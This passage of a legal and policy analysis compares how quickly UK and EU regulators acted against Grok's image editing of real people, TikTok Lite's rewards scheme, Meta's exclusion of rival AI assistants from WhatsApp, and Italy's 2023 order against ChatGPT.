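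Rei-Anderson doubts that simply extending the Act would work, because Parliament designed it to limit the spread of content. Its risk assessment duties refer to how easily and widely users may "disseminate" material, a poor description of a conversation between one person and a machine. The Act also uses the word "algorithm" 22 times without defining it, so it is unclear whether the term includes a language model. A separate category with its own duties could avoid some of these problems, but it would not by itself speed up enforcement, since Ofcom would still have to follow the same steps before ordering a chatbot provider to change anything.

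### The Information Commissioner's investigation

Data protection law could cover the gap because it applies to the use of personal information whether or not anyone shares the result. A photograph of an identifiable woman can be personal data, so the law can apply to a company that alters it in a private chat. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces this law in the UK, contacted X and xAI on 7 January, according to RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X’s data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026).

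On 3 February the ICO (2026) opened formal investigations into whether both companies used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in adequate safeguards against harmful images. Unlike Ofcom's case, these investigations cover the development of Grok as well as its use. In *X marks the spot*, the law firm Macfarlanes called the ICO's route arguably the more straightforward of the two. The ICO had announced no outcome by early December, so its route has not proved quicker so far.

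### Ofcom's proposals of October 2026

The Lords committee asked Ofcom how Parliament could strengthen business disruption measures. In a letter of 6 October, Griffiths suggested several ideas, some of which would have mattered much more than others in the Grok case.

A lower threshold for interim orders would address the problem of evidence. Ofcom could go to court once it had grounds to *suspect* a breach, if the matter was urgent and there was a risk of serious harm to the public interest. Public evidence might have met that test in the first week of January. However, the existing test concerns the risk of harm to individuals, while "the public interest" is much broader and could cover harm that is political or hard to define.

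Griffiths also suggests removing the requirement that a breach be continuing, so that Ofcom could seek pre-emptive orders. A site can now escape an order by blocking UK visitors or going offline, then return when Ofcom's attention has moved elsewhere. The change might also have helped with X, because a company that withdraws a feature shortly before a hearing can argue that there is nothing left to restrain. A pre-emptive order could cover the risk of the feature returning.

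*Dynamic orders* target operators who move a blocked site to a new address. Griffiths wants the law to state clearly that Ofcom can extend an order, without returning to court, to copies with the same content or branding. This would help against small nudification sites, which are cheap to set up again, but would matter little for a social network with one well-known address.

A further proposal would allow an order against a company solely because it had not paid a fine. By the date of the letter, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the early cases involved small overseas services with no assets in the UK, and Ofcom expects larger companies to be more likely to pay. The low payment rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a fine would work against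 X.

The last idea is the most important for speed. Griffiths concedes that a court-led process would not be particularly quick even with all these changes, and suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself require a provider to act in urgent cases. This would be an interim measure in the ordinary sense, and it would bind X directly. It could also be narrow. For example, Ofcom could order X to disable picture editing for UK users for four weeks without restricting the rest of the network.

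How much harm this would have prevented depends on when Ofcom used it. If X had switched off the feature worldwide on 5 January, the day of Ofcom's first contact, users would have made roughly 1.3 million fewer sexualised images by the end of 8 January. An order on 12 January, when the investigation opened, would have prevented none of those images. To make a large difference, Ofcom would have had to act before it received X's explanation. A UK order would also have had a smaller effect than a worldwide switch-off, because the Act does not require platforms to restrict what users outside the UK can see.

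### Free expression

In January, Musk accused the UK government of looking for an excuse for censorship. Even if he is wrong, blocking X would be a serious problem, because people in the UK use it to read the news, argue and organise, and nearly all of them had nothing to do with the images. Ofcom cites the effect on free expression as a reason for the high bar for blocking a service. The usual reply is that a judge would have to find the block proportionate, but this protects speech mainly by making a block unlikely, which leaves Ofcom without a practical remedy in a case like this one.

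An order against the feature alone would restrict much less. Users could no longer have Grok alter other people's pictures, but they could still post whatever they liked and edit photographs with other software. Some lawful uses would be lost, such as satire of politicians and edits requested by the person pictured. But UK law already prohibits sharing intimate images of people without their consent, and women who expect strangers to use Grok to undress them in pictures may stop posting photographs or leave the network, which limits their freedom of expression too. Since the order would restrict only one tool for a few weeks, the balance seems to favour it.

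Giving Ofcom the power to suspend a feature on suspicion, without a court's approval, is harder to defend. Ofcom describes itself as "not a censor" because it judges a platform's systems and does not tell companies which posts to remove. It would be closer to being one if it could suspend features while ministers were publicly demanding action. It might also use the power later against a feature mainly for spreading unwelcome opinions.

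Parliament could reduce this danger by limiting the power to serious illegal content, setting a short expiry date and requiring a hearing soon after the order, much as Italy does for urgent orders in competition cases. Griffiths accepts the need for "appropriate limits and safeguards" but does not say what they should be, even though the case for the power depends heavily on them.

Pre-emptive orders would restrict a service that is no longer breaking the law. An order that took effect only if the service became available in the UK again would largely address this objection. Under a dynamic order, Ofcom could mistake an unrelated site for a copy, so the site's owner would need a quick way to challenge the decision.

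Extending the Act to private chats also raises privacy concerns. Rei-Anderson warns that duties on illegal content could lead providers to monitor individual conversations. The government in effect replies that privacy is part of the problem, because parents and regulators cannot easily see what a chatbot tells a child. A provider can also refuse a request automatically without storing the conversation or showing it to staff, although filters make mistakes and the threat of a large fine encourages companies to block too much. Rei-Anderson's other example, Hugging Face, is more difficult. Developers share a great many AI models for download on the website, and it is not clear how it could assess the risk that someone might later use each one to make illegal images on their own computer.

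## TikTok Lite and Grok under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Commission already has the kind of power that Ofcom suggested Parliament consider. Under the DSA, it can order a very large platform to suspend a feature during an investigation, without first going to court. In April 2024 the Commission threatened to suspend a rewards scheme on TikTok, and TikTok withdrew the scheme two days later. This is the clearest example of a fast result under the DSA, although the scheme was not an AI feature. The Commission opened a case about Grok on X in January 2026 and had not decided it by early December.

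### Seven days to stop TikTok's rewards scheme

In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain. Adults could earn points by watching videos, liking posts, following creators or inviting friends, and exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission feared that the scheme would encourage addictive use. It worried most about children, because it suspected that TikTok had no effective way of checking ages.

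On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment for TikTok Lite, according to *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* (Lacourt, 2024). TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings, gave TikTok one more day to produce the document, and said it intended to suspend the app's rewards scheme across the EU. It suspected a prima facie breach because TikTok had not produced the assessment, and it saw a risk of serious damage to users' mental health (European Commission, 2024). TikTok had until 24 April to argue against the suspension. It suspended the scheme itself that day, a week after the first request.

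The Commission therefore never issued the order. TikTok then offered commitments, which are promises that the Commission can make legally binding. It promised to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not to launch another programme that would get round the withdrawal. The Commission made these commitments binding and closed the case on 5 August, 105 days after opening it (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). This was the first DSA case that the Commission had closed.

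If TikTok brought the scheme back, the Commission could fine it for breaking the commitments without proving that the scheme was harmful. But the Commission closed the case without establishing whether the rewards made anyone use TikTok compulsively. Users in two countries lost their vouchers because of a suspicion, which is a small loss but would be a larger one for a feature that people relied on.

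### How a missing document speeds up a case

TikTok was missing the risk assessment that the DSA requires before a platform launches a critical new function. Under the text from the Council of the EU, the assessment must be specific to the service, cover gender-based violence and harm to minors, among other risks, and consider how quickly and widely illegal content could spread. The platform must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request. It must also send the Commission a report of the results without undue delay once the assessment is complete.

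If a platform launches an important new function and the Commission receives no report, the Commission has a reason to be suspicious before it has studied the function. It can demand the report on a short deadline, even before opening proceedings, and a platform that did the work before launch should be able to send it the same day. In the TikTok Lite case, the Commission suspected a prima facie breach five days after its first request.

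The Commission must still show that the function was likely to have a critical impact, and the company can dispute this. TikTok would have had difficulty disputing it because it had built a new app around paying people to spend time on TikTok.

A company can also avoid the quick route by writing a poor assessment. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for CCDH by Sarah K (2026), describes two such cases. The Commission found that the shopping platform Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce rather than examining its own service. The Commission also called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary".

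Such disputes take much longer. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, published on 3 December 2026, the European Commission provisionally concluded that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements. It had opened that investigation in April 2024, the same month as the TikTok Lite case. TikTok might have kept its scheme running much longer if it had sent even a weak report on 18 April.

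### The interim-measures power

Article 70 of the DSA lets the Commission order interim measures only after it has opened proceedings that could lead to a finding of non-compliance. The Commission must also show a prima facie breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to users. This test is easier to meet than the one in competition law, under which the Commission ordered Meta in June 2026 to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* covers the reasoning).

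The article sets no maximum length for an interim order. A platform that ignores one risks the same maximum fine as for breaking the DSA's other rules, and the Commission can also charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply.

The DSA sets no minimum time for a company to respond to a proposed interim measure. The 14-day minimum for replying to preliminary findings does not expressly cover such measures. The Commission gave TikTok two days, which is probably enough to say whether a document exists but very little time to gather evidence on whether a rewards scheme is addictive. Because TikTok gave in, no court had to decide whether two days were fair.

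The DSA also has a crisis procedure. A board of national regulators has 48 hours to vote on whether to recommend action, and the Commission can then require platforms to act for up to three months. But the platform chooses its own measures, and the procedure covers only serious threats to public security or public health. The Commission would have struggled to fit sexualised images of private individuals into that definition, so Article 70 was the more realistic route for Grok.

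### The Commission's response to Grok

X had offered Grok's text and image tools in various forms since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). The Commission was asking about them before the surge of sexualised images. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the Commission formally requested information on 19 September 2025, including about antisemitic posts Grok had made that summer. On 5 January 2026, X also answered questions about alleged Holocaust denial by Grok, according to a summary by the news aggregator Ground News.

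On the same day, the Commission called the images of undressed women and children unlawful and appalling. On 8 January it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, extending an earlier order about X's algorithms and illegal content, as GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reports. The Commission had not yet opened an investigation, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*. The order preserved evidence for a later case but did not stop the feature during the surge.

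X limited Grok's image tools to paying users about a day later. The Commission noted the change but said it "doesn't change our fundamental issue", according to Agence Europe's *X’s restricting Grok AI to paying users “doesn’t change” fundamental issue*. X did not say whether it had acted because of the European reaction. The Commission was more welcoming on 14 January, when X announced its block on using Grok to undress real people. Foo and Meijer of Reuters quote a spokesperson who promised to "carefully assess" the new measures and to use all the Commission's DSA powers if the measures proved ineffective.

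The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January, four weeks after the date CCDH gives for the edit button's launch and 12 days after X's second restriction. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions, including the spread of illegal images and harm to women. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation also covers whether X carried out a specific risk assessment for Grok before deployment and sent the report to the Commission. The TikTok Lite case had moved so quickly because of the same question.

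Mann (2026), in *EC probes Grok, X*, lists the articles at issue as 34(1) and (2) on assessing risks, 35(1) on reducing them, and 42(2) on reporting. In the adopted text, however, the duty to send risk reports to the Commission is in Article 42(4), while 42(2) mainly concerns content moderation staff. On the same day, the Commission widened a separate investigation into X's recommender system, open since December 2023, to cover X's planned switch to a system based on Grok.

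In its January announcement, the Commission mentioned interim measures only as a possibility, "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service". It did not say it intended to suspend anything, whereas with TikTok Lite it named the measure and set a deadline for objections on the day it opened the case. There is no sign that it later proposed interim measures against X. The Commission must publish any interim order it adopts, but it could have warned X privately.

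After the case opened, a Commission official said X's changes had not removed the broader concerns and that X had lacked "effective mitigating measures", according to a Guardian report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*. By early December, more than ten months after opening the case, the Commission had announced no preliminary findings on Grok. Its order to keep documents expires at the end of December unless the Commission extends it again.

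### What national regulators could still do

Once the Commission opens a case on a suspected DSA breach, national regulators lose their DSA powers over that breach, so they cannot use the DSA to act sooner if the Commission moves slowly. This mattered less for Grok, because only the Commission can enforce the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, even when it has no case open. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises some of X's other duties because X has its EU base there, but it could not have ordered X to suspend Grok for a missing risk assessment even in the first week of January, before the case opened. A national regulator that suspects such a breach can ask the Commission to look into it.

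The Irish regulator is helping with the investigation and can use its own investigative powers when the Commission asks. Although the DSA centralizes enforcement, national authorities keep their powers under other laws, such as data protection and criminal law, and may be able to respond faster if one of those laws covers the harm.

### Whether the Grok breach was harder to prove

If X never assessed Grok, the Commission could have used the same argument against X that it used against TikTok. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X's published reports have a serious omission. None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk.

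Vergnolle concluded from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that Grok is either part of X's own service or a system related to it. In both cases, X should have assessed it, even if X argues that Grok is a separate product made by another company, xAI, because the DSA covers a platform's "related systems" as well as the service itself. Vergnolle wants the Commission to make clear that platforms cannot leave integrated services out of their reports. Otherwise, a company could avoid assessing its riskiest feature by having a sister company build it.

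The reports also treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of checking ages and controlling access to the platform. One called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X underestimated the danger and so failed to introduce adequate safeguards. This is a good criticism, but it concerns the quality of the reports, and the Commission usually takes much longer to establish poor quality than an omission.

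The omission is strong evidence but not conclusive. The earliest of the three reports probably dates from 2023, before Grok's image tools were on X. Platforms can also remove confidential material from the published versions, and X might have written a separate, unpublished assessment for Grok. The Commission has not said whether it received one. It could have found out within days by setting a deadline, as it did with TikTok.

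The timing is also less clear for Grok than for TikTok Lite, which was a new app with a clear launch. X added Grok's abilities in stages, and users had been asking Grok to undress people since at least May 2025. X could argue that the edit button only made an existing function easier to use and so did not need a new assessment. I doubt this would succeed if X never assessed the earlier function either, but it gives X's lawyers more to dispute than TikTok's had.

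The missing document was probably easier to prove in the TikTok Lite case, but the evidence for a risk of serious damage was much stronger for Grok. The Commission only suspected that TikTok Lite might be addictive, while anyone could see Grok's sexualised pictures of real people on X, and the Commission itself said that the risks appeared "to have materialised". Difficulty of proof may therefore explain a delay of days or weeks, but it does not convincingly explain why the Commission never publicly proposed a suspension.

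### Whether X's changes removed the urgency

X's own restrictions better explain what happened after 14 January. Article 70 allows interim measures only when the matter is urgent, and both restrictions were in place by the time the Commission opened its case. The Commission's condition about "meaningful adjustments" suggests that it was waiting to see whether the restrictions worked.

They worked only in part. In February and March, Fontana and colleagues still found sexualised pictures of real people in Grok's public replies. The Commission could then have proposed a narrower measure, such as suspending edits of photographs of people in the EU until X had fixed its filters. It would have had to show that the remaining abuse was urgent, which was possible but harder than in the first week of January.

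X's changes cannot explain why the Commission did not act before 9 January, because the feature was then running without either restriction. A quick threat might also have led to a more complete result. TikTok withdrew its whole scheme when it faced an order to do so, while X decided how far its own restrictions would go and left gaps in both.

X also had more to lose than TikTok. TikTok gave up a recent scheme in two countries, and the rest of its business was unaffected. Grok is central to Musk's AI company, and Musk had personally promoted the image editor. X might have contested a suspension in court rather than give in within two days. The TikTok Lite case therefore shows how quickly a threat can work when a company would rather comply, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if a company resisted.

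### Whether US pressure held the Commission back

The Commission had fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, seven weeks before it opened the Grok case. The fine was for breaches unconnected with Grok, including misleading blue checkmarks, and it increased tensions with the US government. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's court challenge to the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The department accused the Commission of overreach and said it would not tolerate attempts to control American companies. Vergnolle also describes intense US pressure to scale back enforcement of the DSA.

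If this pressure were the main reason for the delay, we would expect cases against companies from other countries to move faster. The DSA investigations with known dates only weakly support that prediction.

| Investigation | Opened | Preliminary findings | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: checkmarks, advertising and research data | December 2023 | July 2024 | 7 months |
| TikTok: addictive design | February 2024 | February 2026 | 24 months |
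| Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | December 2026 | about 32 months |
| X: Grok | January 2026 | None by early December 2026 | More than 10 months so far |

The Commission took two years to reach preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), even though TikTok belongs to a Chinese company, ByteDance. The Grok case is not slow by that standard, but it is slower than X's earlier case, in which the Commission reached preliminary findings before the current US administration took office. That difference is consistent with political pressure slowing the Grok case, but the earlier case is only one comparison, and it concerned simpler questions, such as whether a paid checkmark misled users.

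The Commission has also continued to act against American companies. It opened the Grok investigation, imposed the interim order on Meta in June and issued the findings on scam advertisements in December. A spokesperson told Cook and Chan that the Commission was enforcing its laws objectively and had a solid case against X. We would expect the Commission to say this whether or not the pressure was working, so its actions are better evidence.

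These actions make it unlikely that the Commission has stopped enforcing its rules against US platforms. But suspending a feature that Musk had promoted, weeks after fining his company, would have been more confrontational than opening an investigation, and officials may have chosen the investigation partly for that reason. Without records of their discussions, it is hard to say how much this mattered. X's partial fixes gave the Commission a legal reason to wait, whether or not it also had a political one.

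### Whether the TikTok timetable would have been fast enough

The Commission would probably have acted too late to prevent most of the harm even if it had treated X exactly as it treated TikTok. If it had demanded Grok's risk assessment on 5 January, when it condemned the images, and X had followed the TikTok timetable, X would have suspended the feature on 12 January. That is three days after X first restricted the feature, although the suspension would have been complete and the restriction was only partial.

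To act during the surge, the Commission would have had to start much sooner. A demand on 29 December, which CCDH gives as the launch date, would have led to a suspension on 5 January. If the suspension had applied worldwide, it could have prevented roughly 1.3 million sexualised images. But the Commission proposed to suspend TikTok's scheme only in the EU, and an order against X with the same limit would have prevented far fewer images.

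A final decision will take even longer to have any effect. If the Commission finds that X broke its risk duties, X will have to draw up an action plan. The board of national regulators then has a month to comment, and the Commission has another month to decide whether the plan is sufficient. After the December 2025 fine, the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies only in mid-July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

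The Commission had a better opportunity in September 2025, three months before the edit button appeared. It was already questioning X about Grok and could have demanded the risk assessment for Grok's image tools. Without a surge of images, it might have struggled to show enough urgency for a suspension. But if X had no assessment, the Commission could have opened a case over that and pressed X to examine how people might misuse image editing before offering it on every posted picture.

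## WhatsApp and rival AI assistants: interim measures in competition law

In June 2026 the Commission issued a formal interim order against Meta, though under competition law rather than the DSA. The order required Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp free of charge while the Commission investigated whether excluding them was illegal. It came 237 days after Meta introduced the exclusion and 187 days after the Commission opened its case. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, took 27 days to issue an order against the same conduct.

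### How Meta closed WhatsApp to its rivals

Businesses such as travel agents connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp Business API. AI companies used it to offer general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and the Spanish assistant Luzia, which people could message like any other contact. Meta added its own assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in March 2025.

On 15 October 2025, Meta changed the interface's terms to ban companies whose main service there was an AI assistant. A restaurant could still use AI to take orders. The ban applied at once to newcomers, while companies already on WhatsApp had until 15 January 2026 to leave. Meta AI was already ahead of its main rival on the app. In its decision on the case, the AGCM (2025) put Meta AI's daily users on WhatsApp in Italy at 500,000 to 1 million in November, against 50,000 to 500,000 for ChatGPT. (It published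 only ranges, to protect business secrets.)

Authorities therefore had three months' warning, unlike with Grok's edit button, and an order before 15 January could have prevented any interruption to existing services. The Commission opened its case on 4 December after complaints from smaller companies, including the developer of the assistant Poke, according to GDN Online. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, told journalists interim measures could come before January if necessary, but they came 145 days after the ban took full effect.

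### The two-part test

To order interim measures under Article 8(1) of Regulation 1/2003, the main EU law on enforcing the competition rules, the Commission must show a prima facie breach and an urgent need to act because of a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition.

The case concerned abuse of a dominant position. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta had at first sight dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) since at least January 2023. It then closed an interface it had developed for other companies and previously left open to them. The law firm Steptoe says this history helped the Commission, because the legal test is easier to meet when a dominant company withdraws access it had already granted. When such a company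 refuses access for the first time, an authority generally has to show that rivals cannot do without it. Steptoe still expects a dispute over whether WhatsApp is indispensable or merely attractive before the final decision.

Under the second part of the test, the Commission had to show a risk of lasting damage to the market. Lost customers were not enough, because rivals might win them back. In April 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that people can easily switch between assistants that know nothing about them, but that an assistant's memory of past conversations would increasingly set it apart. Someone who spends a year with Meta AI because it is the only assistant in WhatsApp may therefore have a reason to stay with it after the others return, which could make the damage last. This forecast is plausible, but the Commission had to act on it before anyone could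 check it.

The only earlier interim order under this regulation was against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019 (Ribera, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). The Commission's press release from the same day as those remarks wrongly gives the year as 2009. Broadcom had exclusivity clauses in its contracts with six major customers, and the Commission ordered it to stop applying them during the investigation (PPC Land, *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*, 2026). The case ended about a year after it opened, when Broadcom agreed to suspend such arrangements for seven years. According to Steptoe, the Broadcom decision established that interim measures can address gradual harm as well as an immediate threat. The Commission needed that precedent for WhatsApp, where it feared a slow shift of users towards Meta AI.

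An older case helps explain why the Commission rarely uses this power. In 2001, the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health, but the court suspended them within a few months. The court seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning and did not consider the harm irreparable. The Commission eventually withdrew the measures.

The Digital Markets Act, which gives the largest platforms a list of specific duties, also allows interim measures, but only when a platform appears to have breached one of those duties. Steptoe finds none that properly fits Meta's ban. Competition law can cover conduct that legislators did not foresee, but regulators must establish dominance and abuse in each case.

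### Why Italy was faster

Both authorities gave Meta access to the evidence, a chance to reply in writing and a hearing.

| Step | Italy | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the procedure | 25 November 2025 | 4 December 2025 |
| Set out its preliminary case | 25 November 2025 | 9 February 2026 |
| Received Meta's written reply | 5 December 2025 | 2 March 2026 |
| Set out a revised case | Not needed | 15 April 2026 |
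| Held a hearing | 16 December 2025 | 5 May 2026 |
| Adopted the order | 22 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 |
| Days from opening to order | 27 | 187 |
| Days from Meta's new terms to order | 68 | 237 |

The AGCM already knew the market because it had been investigating how Meta built Meta AI into WhatsApp since July 2025. It interviewed OpenAI five days after Meta changed the terms, and Meta two days later. Counted from the OpenAI interview, its work on the ban took nine weeks rather than 27 days, which is still much faster than the Commission.

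The AGCM also combined two steps by explaining, in the decision that opened the interim procedure, why Meta's conduct appeared to break the law. Meta could therefore start on its defence immediately. The Commission took 67 days after opening its case to produce a *statement of objections*, which sets out its preliminary case so that the company can reply. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* explains that the Commission follows largely the same steps for an interim order as for a final finding of breach.

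Norton Rose Fulbright also says that national authorities face a lower legal threshold than the Commission. There is little sign of this in the wording of the Italian law. Like EU law, it requires urgency and a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition, and its "summary examination" of whether there is a breach is close to the Commission's "at first sight" test. Procedure therefore probably explains most of the difference. In February 2026 the Commission was preparing to revise Regulation 1/2003, and Norton Rose Fulbright thought the revision was more likely to shorten the procedural steps than to make the test much easier.

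The AGCM held a hearing rather than using its emergency power to skip one. Meta consulted the file on six days and argued its case before the authority's board. Its lawyers had only ten days to prepare the written defence, which is tight for a dispute about how a market will develop, but they could add to it at a hearing 11 days later.

The quick order had a weakness, however. In its public announcement, *A576* (2025), AGCM told Meta to suspend the new terms immediately and preserve rivals' access, but did not mention a price. By February, according to Norton Rose Fulbright, Meta had responded by charging rival assistants to use WhatsApp in Italy. If those charges resembled the ones it later introduced elsewhere, the order prevented a complete ban but may not have kept WhatsApp affordable for small companies.

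Brazil's competition authority also issued an order on 12 January, before the ban took full effect, but a federal court suspended the order shortly afterwards at Meta's request.

### How an offer of paid access extended the case

Meta replied to the Commission's objections on 2 March 2026, and two days later it replaced the ban with a fee for general-purpose assistants. According to the European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*, the Commission concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban. It sent Meta a supplementary statement of objections on 15 April and gave it another chance to reply. It also extended the case to Italy, which it had previously left to the AGCM.

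The Commission issued the order 55 days after the supplementary statement. If it had moved that quickly after the first statement, it would have issued the order on 5 April, so Meta's change of policy may have delayed the order by about two months. Hancock reports in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* that Meta made another offer in May, of free access for one month.

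The Commission was right to examine the fee, because a company that fixes a problem should not face the same order as one that does nothing. But the procedure also gives companies a reason to make partial offers. Each offer can require new objections and a new reply, while the company keeps most of the advantage it gained from the original conduct. X's partial restrictions on Grok similarly weakened the case for urgent action. An early order covering price as well as access would reduce this incentive, because a prohibitive fee would breach the order instead of starting another round of objections and replies.

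### Meta's arguments and the answers to them

The Commission published its full decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex, Meta argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that paid access had solved the problem. The Commission rejected all three arguments. The Italian decision contains much of the evidence on the first two, although that evidence comes mainly from companies that wanted the order.

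Meta could point out that Gemini, Claude and Grok had succeeded without being on WhatsApp. Luzia's developer, Elcano, answered that small companies, unlike big ones, cannot reach people through their own products. When Elcano tried to move Luzia's WhatsApp users to its own app in 2024, its total monthly users fell by 50–60%. It expected at most half of its WhatsApp users to follow it elsewhere after the ban, and possibly almost none. OpenAI said that most people who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp had never used it before, and that few downloaded the app when it encouraged them to move. This evidence shows that WhatsApp is valuable to rival assistants, but not that they cannot compete without it. Meta also told investors that people used Meta AI more on WhatsApp than on any of its other apps, which supports the rivals' case.

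A Meta spokesperson said that AI chatbots had "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). Heavy traffic can be a good reason to limit use or charge for it, but it does not explain a total ban. OpenAI had offered to contribute to the cost of running the infrastructure, and Elcano had asked Meta to exempt at least some types of message. The AGCM found that neither approach succeeded. Meanwhile, Meta was integrating its own assistant more deeply into the app.

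Meta had charged AI assistants before, which strengthens the argument about fees. Elcano's payments rose from about $5,000 a month after Luzia's launch in 2023 to more than $1 million just over a year later. Meta made these messages free only in November 2024, less than a year before the ban. A fee is therefore not unusual in itself, and Ribera objected to its level, which the Commission considered too high for competitors to sustain. Yet the order requires free access. To set a reasonable fee, the Commission would have had to study Meta's costs, which could have taken months, whereas it could restore the old terms immediately.

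### What the order requires

Meta had five working days, until 16 June, to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. The order lasts until the Commission reaches a final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Based on Meta's 2024 turnover of €152 billion, those maximums would be about €15 billion and €21 million a day. When Steptoe wrote its analysis, after the deadline, nobody had publicly confirmed whether Meta had restored access.

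Three years is a long time for a measure based on a breach that the Commission has not yet proved. Ribera argued that the burden on Meta is small because it only has to resume what it was doing before and build nothing new. That is a good reason to choose this remedy, but it does little to justify keeping it in place for three years. The three-year limit does give the Commission a reason to finish its investigation, which has no legal deadline.

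### The overreach objection and the appeal

Meta said the Commission was letting OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free. It called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay", according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). The complaint has some merit, because OpenAI could probably afford a fee that would drive a start-up off WhatsApp. The Commission could have addressed it by limiting the order to small companies, but that would have let Meta keep out ChatGPT, which Meta regards as its main competitor, and would have done less to preserve users' choice of assistant.

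Meta appealed the order to the EU's General Court in August 2026. *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) reported the appeal, and Meta's lawyers at Slaughter and May confirmed it. There was no sign of a ruling by early December. An appeal does not automatically suspend an order, so Meta has to comply in the meantime unless the court decides otherwise. If the court annuls the order because the harm was not urgent or irreparable, the Commission will probably be even more reluctant to impose interim measures.

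### How lost competition differs from harm to people in images

Lost competition mainly harms companies at first, and harms users later if they end up with fewer or worse assistants to choose from. A person who lost ChatGPT on WhatsApp could open the ChatGPT app the same day. The people whom Grok depicted undressed had no such alternative, and their harm began when the picture appeared.

The harm also builds up unevenly, so a constant daily rate describes it poorly. With WhatsApp, the first weeks might do little damage, but the damage could then rise sharply if a start-up runs out of money or most users settle on Meta AI. Poke's developer told the AGCM that the ban threatened its existence and would make it harder to raise capital. Nobody could predict when that point would come, so the Commission could reasonably take a few weeks for a fair hearing, but by June it was taking a growing risk.

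Unlike the spread of a fake picture, lost competition can be partly restored, because rivals that return to WhatsApp can try to win back their users. Elcano's experience suggests that many people stay with whatever is already in the app, which made it harder for Luzia to move its users out of WhatsApp and may now make it harder to win them back from Meta AI.

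## ChatGPT in Italy: urgent orders under data protection law

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted even faster against ChatGPT in March 2023 than the country's competition authority later did against Meta. Ten days after a data breach at OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, the Garante ordered the company, without a hearing, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with new privacy notices and controls. The investigation continued for another 18 months and ended in a €15 million fine. A court annulled the fine in 2026 because the case should have passed to Ireland before the fine was imposed.

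### From the data breach to the emergency order

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that fined OpenAI.

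The Garante learned of the breach from press reports and opened an investigation that covered much more than the bug. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) describes four apparent failings. OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT also gave inaccurate information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms reserved the service for people aged 13 or over. On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy as soon as it received the order. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy.

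The first restraint therefore came ten days after the breach but 120 days after launch. The longer period is the better measure of delay, because OpenAI had already fixed the bug before the order, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), and the other failings dated from the launch. The Garante acted very quickly once it started work, almost four months after launch.

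The order could also do little about data OpenAI had already used. Blocking Italian visitors kept their new conversations out of OpenAI's systems, but it did not undo the training of existing models, which people in other countries continued to use.

### The legal power and the urgency procedure

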